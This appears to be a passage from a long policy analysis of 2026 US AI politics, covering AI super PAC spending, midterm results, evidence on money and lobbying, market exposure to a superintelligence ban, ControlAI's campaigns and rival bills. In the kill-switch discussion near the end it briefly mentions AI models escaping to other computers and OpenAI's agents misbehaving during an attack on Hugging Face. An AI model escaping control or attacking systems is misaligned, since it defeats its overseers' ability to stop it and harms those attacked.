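Leading the Future, the biggest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with around $100 million in funding, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. One of its super PACs supports Democrats and another supports Republicans.

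By December, the group Leading the Future had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Half of the spending supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the remaining 22% opposed Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York and the only candidate the group spent money against.

Public First began a few months later as a counterweight and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to the network's parent non-profit, Public First Action, and said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). By 1 December the network's Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million on races and its Republican arm $7.88 million, about $26.4 million in total (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026, and *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Transformer's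 *Public First* (2026) lists donations to a third super PAC in the network, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and six-figure sums from several Anthropic employees. One OpenAI employee gave $5,000, although OpenAI's president helps fund the opposing network.

White told WYSU that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". *Networks*, a page of her Citation Needed tracker, adds that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its own business. Neither network is campaigning for a ban, so legislators who support a ban can't count on either network to defend them.

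The safety side is less open about its money than one might expect. Anthropic stipulated that nobody could use its gift on federal elections. Yet by the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $24 million to the three super PACs, going by the receipts that Transformer lists. That money must have come from other donors, and the non-profit does not have to name them. Anthropic's gift may also have helped indirectly, by paying for other work and so freeing money for elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this secrecy, although Transformer itself is sympathetic to AI safety. (Leading the Future has a non-profit with undisclosed donors too.)

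Whether the industry outspent its critics depends on what one counts. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, more than Leading the Future had spent by December. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving before the midterms at over $180 million. That figure includes Anthropic's donations and counts what donors gave to political groups, much of which the groups kept or spent on other things.

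### The midterm results

The most widely quoted figure for the midterms is White's estimate that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million. White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes most of this, $170 million, to crypto. Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That total combines groups for and against strict regulation, and Leading the Future accounts for slightly less than half of it.

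The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by the super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio. Adding up the spending in each race on her list gives only $7–8 million in losing money from AI groups.

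The two AI networks spent money in seven of the close races that White and Sataua describe, some of it in the primary.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Don Davis (D) |
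| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future backed the winner in one of four races, and Public First in two of four. Party explains these results better than the issue of AI does. Democrats did well overall that night and won all six of these races in which they had a candidate. Both networks lost when they backed a Republican against a Democrat.

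The results are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy, because super PACs advertise on whatever subject they think will win. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups rarely mentioned their own industries and instead promised to fight President Trump, Fortune (2026) reported. South Carolina was an exception, because Andrews attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, conclude that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

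#### How to win 92% of the time

A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's total is similar, at 84 of 92 races, or 91%. But by her count, 74 of those wins came in races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite. Fairshake won only 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%, and these were the races in which its money could have made a difference.

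Leading the Future also mostly backed favourites. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, Stan reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Sledge suggests the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

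Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" but said little about its own largest loss. In June it had spent about $15 million supporting Bores, a co-author of New York's main AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him, and he lost. The industry's victory was doubtful, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres. In an article reprinted by Encode AI, the policy analyst Dean Ball said it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

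### The threat of spending

Election results can't show how many legislators stayed quiet to avoid an attack, because a threat that works requires no spending and leaves no record. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto investor who donates to candidates open to regulating AI, told Curi he got involved out of fear that politicians would feel unable to speak because a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would go after them.

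The threat has limits, though, because a super PAC can't attack everyone. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores. As a made-up example, suppose it would attack two supporters of a ban, chosen at random, and that each attack lowers a member's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If five members support the ban, each has a 40% chance of being attacked and loses 4 points on average. If fifty support it, each has a 4% chance and loses 0.4 points. The threat therefore works best against the first few sponsors, and each new cosponsor makes the bill a little safer for the rest. Donors can give more, but Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff.

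Legislators' fear of a political group also depends on its reputation for defeating opponents. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and claimed credit when he lost. In 2026 Brown won the state's other Senate seat despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent to stop him. White thinks legislators now have much less reason to be afraid. Some may still want to avoid an attack like the one Brown survived, which was among the most expensive in the country.

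### Does money change votes?

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donor's wishes. In the paper's own analysis, most of the apparent effect disappeared after controlling for each legislator's party, voters and general outlook. Donors tend to give to legislators who already agree with them, as oil companies do when they give to members who already favor the oil industry.

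Studies of phone calls face the same difficulty. It also applies to the analysis of 666 House votes described earlier, but donors' tendency to fund allies would not obviously explain why money mattered more when other news distracted the press. Money may therefore change some votes that few people are watching, though many people would watch a final vote on a ban.

All 40 studies came before super PACs, so they don't measure the effect of super PAC spending. Most looked at direct contributions, which the law limits to a few thousand dollars per election. An $8 million attack campaign could affect a legislator in ways that a $5,000 cheque doesn't.

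### Donors get meetings

The evidence on access is better because Kalla and Broockman's test of meeting requests, described earlier, was an experiment. A member of Congress or chief of staff was available in 12.5% of the offices that expected donors, compared with 2.4% of those that expected constituents. Only about a dozen such meetings took place, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

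The industry's direct donations look more like an attempt to gain access to politicians than to decide elections. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats. Both men were certain to win, and both have a great deal of influence over which bills reach a vote.

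Donors concerned about AI safety can buy access in the same way, and some presumably do. People who can call their representatives but can't donate are at a disadvantage.

### Keeping a bill off the agenda

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, is the largest study of what lobbying achieves. They took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money won only about half the time, whether they measured campaign contributions or spending on lobbying.

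Money may matter more than that result suggests. Rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, which makes it hard to detect the effect of either. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing law already reflects earlier contests, which wealthy interests may have won. And the study could include only issues that somebody was lobbying on, so it would miss any issue that money kept from coming up.

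There is some direct evidence that money affects what happens before a vote. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) studied three issues in House committees and found that contributions were linked more to how much work members did on a bill, such as negotiating and offering amendments, than to how they voted. Contributions seemed to make sympathetic members more active. This was not an experiment, so donors may have given to members who were already the most active. But if contributions do have this effect, it would explain why groups give to allies whose votes they already have.

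The best-known claim about money and policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), which examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent Americans supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported. Support from organised interest groups made a similar difference. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

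Critics accept the data but dispute the conclusion. Affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations to show that the method could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions. On those, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The original study also defined "affluent" as richer than 90% of Americans, a group that includes dentists, so it can't show how much influence much richer people such as Marc Andreessen have.

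The critics' arguments do little to weaken the finding that even changes about four-fifths of the public wanted happened less than half the time. Support for the Sanders and Casar proposal was lower, at 68%, and the companies that oppose a ban don't need to win any votes if a committee never takes it up.

Leading the Future's main demand, a federal override of state AI laws, faces the same obstacle because it would also change the status quo. Congress twice refused to pass an override in 2025, despite support from the president and some of the world's richest companies. The network has pointed out that any AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, a requirement that applies to both a ban and the network's preferred framework.

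In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, support from senior officials was the most useful resource. The side with more of it won more than three-quarters of the time. A president who opposes a ban is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the $20 million that Leading the Future has left.

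## Does the stock market stand in the way of a ban?

A ban would certainly cause large losses. Nearly half the value of America's largest companies is in businesses tied to AI, and their spending supports much of the country's economic growth. Even a president who wanted a ban would have to consider share prices. A sceptic can argue that no government would accept the losses, however many people phoned their representatives, but that depends on who would bear them and how seriously politicians took the danger from AI.

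### How much depends on AI

In October 2026, the 41 AI-related companies that the market analyst Jim Bianco tracks made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies (Bianco, 2026, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*). Of the earlier booms he compared, only nineteenth-century railways made up a larger share of the market. His list is broad, since it includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment.

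If a ban halved the value of all 41 companies, the index would fall by about 24% even if every other company kept its value. The index is worth roughly $60 trillion, so the loss would be about $15 trillion. Halving is an assumption, and it is probably too harsh for the utilities, which would still sell electricity.

About 62% of American adults told Gallup in 2025 that they owned shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, but most don't own many. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares and the poorer half hold about 1%. The median family that owned shares had around $52,000 in them in 2022, so a 24% fall would have cost it about $12,500. That would be painful for someone about to retire, but people who own far more would bear most of the $15 trillion loss.

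The effect on growth is harder to measure. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

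Imports make a big difference to such estimates. Gross domestic product counts only what a country produces, so a chip from Taiwan is added as investment and subtracted as an import. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment added about as much to the growth figures as AI-related imports subtracted. If companies stopped buying chips, much of the immediate loss would therefore fall on Taiwan and South Korea. The loss from cancelled data centres and power stations would fall more on the United States, because American workers build them.

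A crash would also make people spend less. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker attributes the recent growth in consumer spending to rising share prices. Economists commonly estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for every dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a loss of $15 trillion would reduce spending by $450 billion a year, or about 1.4% of the American economy. The true figure would be somewhat lower because foreigners own some of the shares. Together with the lost construction, the drop in spending could still start a recession.

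### September: chipmakers fall, some of their customers rise

On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares closed 3.3% lower and those of its rival AMD closed 4% lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Shares in ASML, which makes chip-making machines, fell 6%, and those in SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell 13%.

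Some of Nvidia's biggest customers did better. By mid-morning in New York, Alphabet had risen almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, Roytburg reported, though Amazon had fallen 1.6%. These companies are hyperscalers, the few that own the largest data centres. Gil Luria, the analyst who expected them to stop building if progress slowed, said their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Amazon had done something similar after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged. Nvidia can't do this because its revenue comes from other companies' spending on data centres.

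Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up.

Investors didn't stay worried for long. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October, about three weeks after the call for a slowdown and two weeks after Sanders and Casar unveiled their full bill, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors would hardly have paid record prices for companies that a ban would ruin if they had thought a ban at all likely.

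### November: the midterms and the sell-off

The midterm elections on 3 November gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% the next day. Microsoft and Amazon each gained more than 5%, but Nvidia came under pressure because investors feared restrictions on data centres (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge following midterm elections, oil plunge* (2026)).

On 5 November the fear spread, and the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on that exchange, closed down 6.4%, a loss of about $2.3 trillion, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%. The hyperscalers fell too this time, but only by 2–4%. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, which left it about 2.8% below its level on election day.

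Investors worried that governments would force pauses in building data centres, according to the Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The sell-off had little to do with a ban on superintelligence. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. This estimate partly supports the sceptic, because a ban would threaten far more capacity.

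Politics only partly explained the fall in AI shares, which had begun before the election. The Nasdaq lost 2.6% on 22 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Interest rates had risen since late summer, which made it harder for smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave to borrow. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. Investors had been paying high prices for shares since at least May, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

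Prices did not recover much afterwards. By 19 November the S&P 500 had fallen for six days in a row and was 8.2% below its October record, though still up 4.8% for the year (ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026)). Even so, demand for Anthropic's shares was strong when they began trading that day. The market rallied in the last week of November, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026)). On 4 December another fall in AI shares erased that week's gain (the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026)). The S&P 500 closed at 7,297, slightly below its level after the sell-off a month earlier.

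War, oil and interest rates also influenced the market on these days. PBS News' *U.S. stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points* (2026) reports that shares generally do well after midterms whoever wins. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) describes the bad business news of 4 December.

| Day | Share prices | Political news about AI | What else moved prices |
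|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Nvidia −3.3%, Nasdaq −0.5% | Executives call for a slowdown | Oil above $108 a barrel; the ten-year Treasury yield touching 5%; fear of a Federal Reserve rate rise |
| 4 November | S&P 500 +1.6%, Nasdaq +1.4% | Democrats win Congress | Oil down more than 8%; the usual rise after midterms; hopes of lower tariffs |
| 5 November | S&P 500 −4.4%, Nvidia −9.3% | Fear of pauses in building data centres | Expensive borrowing; doubts about returns on AI spending; talk of a bubble |
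| 4 December | S&P 500 −1.5%, Nvidia −7.8% | Senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive the day before | OpenAI's revenue nearly 20% below target; Nvidia's accounts expected late; weak jobs figures |

### Working out the chance of a ban from a share price

In principle, a share price contains an estimate of how likely a ban is. Suppose a company is worth *V* if no ban passes and half as much if one does, and investors put the chance of a ban at *p*. If they care only about the average outcome, they will pay

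*p* × 0.5*V* + (1 − *p*) × *V* = *V*(1 − 0.5*p*)

If a ban would halve the company's value, the share price falls by 3% when *p*, the probability investors assign to a ban, rises from zero to 6%. Someone who sees the shares fall 3% on news about a ban can therefore divide the fall by the loss a ban would cause (3% / 50%) and conclude that investors now think a ban is about 6 percentage points more likely. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed loss. If a ban would cost the company only a quarter of its value, the same fall implies a rise of 12 points.

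The method also assumes that nothing else changed, which is rarely true. Applied to Nvidia, it implies that the probability of a ban rose by 6.6 percentage points on 14 September, 18.6 points on 5 November and 15.6 points on 4 December. The last two figures are implausible. The main news about Nvidia on 4 December, for example, was that it would probably file its accounts late. The September figure looks more plausible, but oil and interest rates were also moving against shares that day, and investors were reacting to a voluntary slowdown, which would cost Nvidia less than a ban and was much more likely to happen.

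The same news can also raise and lower a stock price at once. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also told investors that AI was advancing drastically faster. Suppose this raised a company's value without a ban by 2%, but also raised the chance of a ban from zero to 10%, and that a ban would halve the company's value. The price would change by a factor of 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969, a fall of about 3%. Someone who saw only the price change would infer that investors put the chance of a ban at about 6%, when they had put it at 10%.

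Oil and interest rates affect both Nvidia and Microsoft, so the difference between their price changes on 14 September is better evidence of what investors thought about a slowdown than either change alone. But this comparison would miss a general fear of AI regulation that hurt both companies, and interest rates may matter more to Nvidia because many of its customers borrow to buy chips. A committee vote on the Sanders and Casar bill would be more informative, because investors could compare prices a few minutes before and after the result.

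### Do falling markets change political decisions?

On 29 September 2008, the US House rejected a $700 billion plan to rescue the banks by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day. Four days later the House approved a revised version by 263 to 171.

Before the first vote, callers had overwhelmingly opposed the rescue. After the crash, some offices began to hear from people who were frightened for their retirement savings. The market fall therefore seems to have changed votes partly by changing who called. The Senate had also added tax breaks and more generous insurance for bank deposits, and the banks' troubles were getting worse, so the fall was not the only influence on the 58 extra votes. The S&P 500 still lost another 18% in the week after the second vote.

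The second precedent is closer to an AI ban because the government's own policy caused the fall. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced high tariffs on most of America's trading partners, and the S&P 500 lost about 12% in four trading days. On 9 April he suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days, though he raised those on China, and said people had been getting "yippy". The index rose 9.5% that afternoon.

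He also said he had been watching the bond market, which he called "very tricky". Investors usually buy American government bonds when shares crash, which lowers the government's borrowing costs. That April they sold bonds as well, so its borrowing costs rose as shares crashed. Many observers think the rise in borrowing costs worried the White House more than the fall in shares did.

So far, the AI sell-offs have not pushed up government bond yields. On 5 November 2026 the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, and it fell again on 4 December as investors looked for safety. A crash in AI shares might therefore put less pressure on a president than the tariff crash did. That could change if a recession cut tax revenue and the government had to borrow much more.

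In both 2008 and 2025, investors blamed a decision that politicians could undo with one vote or one announcement. Congress would be similarly tempted to repeal a sudden ban, because share prices would jump if it did, and every day of losses would remind members of this. The Democrats who won in November do not take control until January, so it is too early to know whether the sell-off has made them more cautious about data centres.

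Governments have also accepted enormous losses when they believed lives were at stake. In February and March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 34% in about a month, and state governors ordered businesses to close while it was still falling. The parallel with a ban is imperfect, because the virus itself caused much of the damage. Congress also spent about $2 trillion that March to support households and businesses, and a government that banned general AI might have to do something similar. Officials who thought an AI system might kill millions of people would probably accept large losses too, though Trump does not hold that view.

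### Could a ban cost less than investors fear?

The rise in hyperscalers' shares on 14 September suggests that some of the richest companies in the world could tolerate a slowdown, and so might lobby against it less fiercely than Nvidia would. How well they could tolerate a ban depends on its text. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so Microsoft and Alphabet could go on earning money from data centres they have already built. The Sanders and Casar bill might outlaw the best of those models, which could leave some of the data centres little used. Even under MIRI's terms, shareholders would lose the future growth they have paid for.

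A fall in share prices before the vote would help supporters of a ban only if prices fell for some reason other than investors expecting the ban. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion without a ban and $50 billion with one. If investors come to think a ban is 90% likely, the company's value drops to $55 billion. Passing the ban would then cost shareholders only another $5 billion, but rejecting it would gain them $45 billion. The difference between the two outcomes is still $50 billion, so a legislator who cares about share prices has as much reason to vote no as before.

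A ban would cost investors less if AI stocks had already fallen. If a ban halved the value of a company worth $100 billion, investors would lose $50 billion. If they had already decided that AI was less profitable than they had hoped, and the company was worth only $60 billion, they would lose $30 billion. Disappointing revenue at OpenAI could therefore do more to lower the cost of a ban than phone calls to representatives. But a crash could also make a ban seem less urgent, and legislators facing a recession might prefer to rescue the industry, as they rescued the banks in 2008.

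Many voters would not much mind if the boom ended, because most own few shares or none, and data centres are unpopular in both parties. Baker argues that AI companies are taking construction workers and computer chips away from other businesses, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. House building is shrinking too. Less spending on AI would free some of those workers to build homes, although lenders might be slow to finance the building during a crash.

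People without shares can still lose their jobs. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Xinhua, and an economist at the bank ING saw real encouragement only in construction and manufacturing. An electrician who wires data centres may own no Nvidia shares and dislike AI, but she could still phone her representative to oppose a ban that would stop her work.

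## What has the pressure on lawmakers achieved so far?

The campaigns have persuaded more than 150 legislators in Britain, Canada and Germany to sign statements about superintelligence. Sympathetic legislators have introduced bills in London and Washington, but none has become law. The US Congress began to pay much more attention to AI in September 2026, though probably more because of warnings from inside Anthropic, attacks by AI agents and anger about data centres than because of letters about superintelligence.

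### What the campaigns count

ControlAI publishes the most detailed figures. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee per country, the number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to over 100 in two months.

Most of ControlAI's American briefings were with congressional staff. In about nine months, the group met directly with only 18 members of Congress, around 3% of the total, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

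Signatures are slightly better evidence that a campaign is persuading people than briefings and messages, which mainly show its effort. By April 2026 more than 136,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, according to *cheat sheet*, a volunteer's guide to meeting legislators. That is five times as many as the institute's 2023 letter had after six weeks, but only 2% of the 7 million signatures on Google's petition against SOPA.

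By early 2026, about 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages, roughly five each. ControlAI reported a total of over 195,000 by June. Even if all had gone to Congress in one year, each member would have received about seven a week. A congressional office was already getting at least 1,000 contacts a week in 2013, so this would have been less than 1% of its mail and calls.

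### Why British politicians signed

ControlAI has had the most success in Britain. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians there had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed.

The British statement asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it doesn't ask for a ban. It mentions the risk of extinction and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security (ControlAI). The Canadian version asks for an international prohibition, and more than 30 MPs and senators support it, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The German version listed one supporter in April 2026. Its text,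 apparently copied from the Canadian one, still called on Canada to negotiate the agreement (ControlAI).

Briefings seem to have won most of the British signatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only about five to ten signatures. (lgonza belongs to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and declares the conflict of interest.)

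The emails seem to have won far fewer signatures than the advisers did, but they also took much less work. About three full-time advisers spent 16 months on the British campaign, which is roughly 6,800 hours at 1,700 hours a year. If they won 115–120 of the signatures, each one took them nearly 60 hours. At two minutes per email, 10,000 emails took about 330 hours. If those emails won 5–10 signatures, each one took 33–67 hours. On these figures, an hour of a constituent's time achieved about as much as an hour of an adviser's.

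Both estimates are shaky. ControlAI knows who signed but can only guess why. Some MPs may have agreed to a meeting because constituents had written to them, and politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who don't. The randomised experiment described earlier avoided this problem, and a veteran's briefings had no detectable effect in it.

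### From signatures to British law

On 18 March 2026, MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI's help. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

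Sobel has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and elsewhere. It is a private member's bill, meaning a backbencher introduced it rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

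In December 2025, the government was still saying that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office (ControlAI), but most of its supporters are backbenchers and peers, and ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 recorded meetings between ministers and AI companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

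The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to demand a law on carbon emissions, is an earlier example of a successful British campaign. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. But most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem, and Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and an argument that few MPs had heard.

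No government in the four countries where ControlAI works has banned the development of superintelligence. The campaigns have made respectable progress for a group of fewer than 15 people, but only in getting legislators to discuss the subject, through debates in the House of Lords and hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

### September 2026 in Washington

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had just quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed, and one, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years".

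By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session on AI. The following week Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, led members of both parties in a push for rules, according to *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (Common Dreams, 2026). The House Democrats who asked to delay the recess wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI but not about the need to act (CBS News). That wording let them sign together without choosing between a ban and a milder measure.

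The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Campaigns that open by warning of extinction run this risk, although ControlAI says that speaking bluntly is what works.

Republican leaders were in no hurry to act. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. On 15 September Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears of extinction overstated and said the companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day. President Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy", and his main response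 was the voluntary accord he signed with six companies at the end of the month.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a short bill requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. He planned to seek unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and thought any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by the end of the month only a weak measure on the electricity costs of AI had a plausible chance of passing before the election. Congress had not restricted AI development by the midterms.

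### The ban and its rivals

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act competes with several milder bills for sponsors and time.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main content | Would building superintelligence stay legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A permanent ban, preceded by a pause | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut down powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security can order them to | Yes |
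| Frontier AI framework bill | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks; states lose power over AI development for three years | Yes |
| Advanced AI testing bill (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Yes |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Kennedy (R) | Companies must have a kill switch, which they control themselves | Yes |

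Roll Call describes the bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan as the most far-reaching of the bipartisan measures. In mid-September, none of those measures had enough support to reach a House or Senate floor vote. The proposed ban, introduced a week later, will be harder to pass because neither of its lead sponsors is a Republican. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a project of progressives who also want Democratic presidential candidates to take it up.

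Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the Obernolte and Trahan bill because it would override state laws, and in June Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, preferred to wait for a bill from a committee (Miami Herald). Trahan herself says it should "just be the start". A company could comply with it by publishing a frank account of the risks and then carrying on as before.

The Kill Switch Act goes further than Kennedy's version because it would let the government order a shutdown when a company doesn't want one. Kennedy's version would leave that decision to the company, which might lose billions by stopping its best product. Neither switch would reach a copy of a model that had already escaped to other computers, which is the situation that supporters of a ban fear most. The Act would be more useful against a system that misbehaved while still under its developer's control, as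 OpenAI's agents were when the attack on Hugging Face began.

### After the midterms

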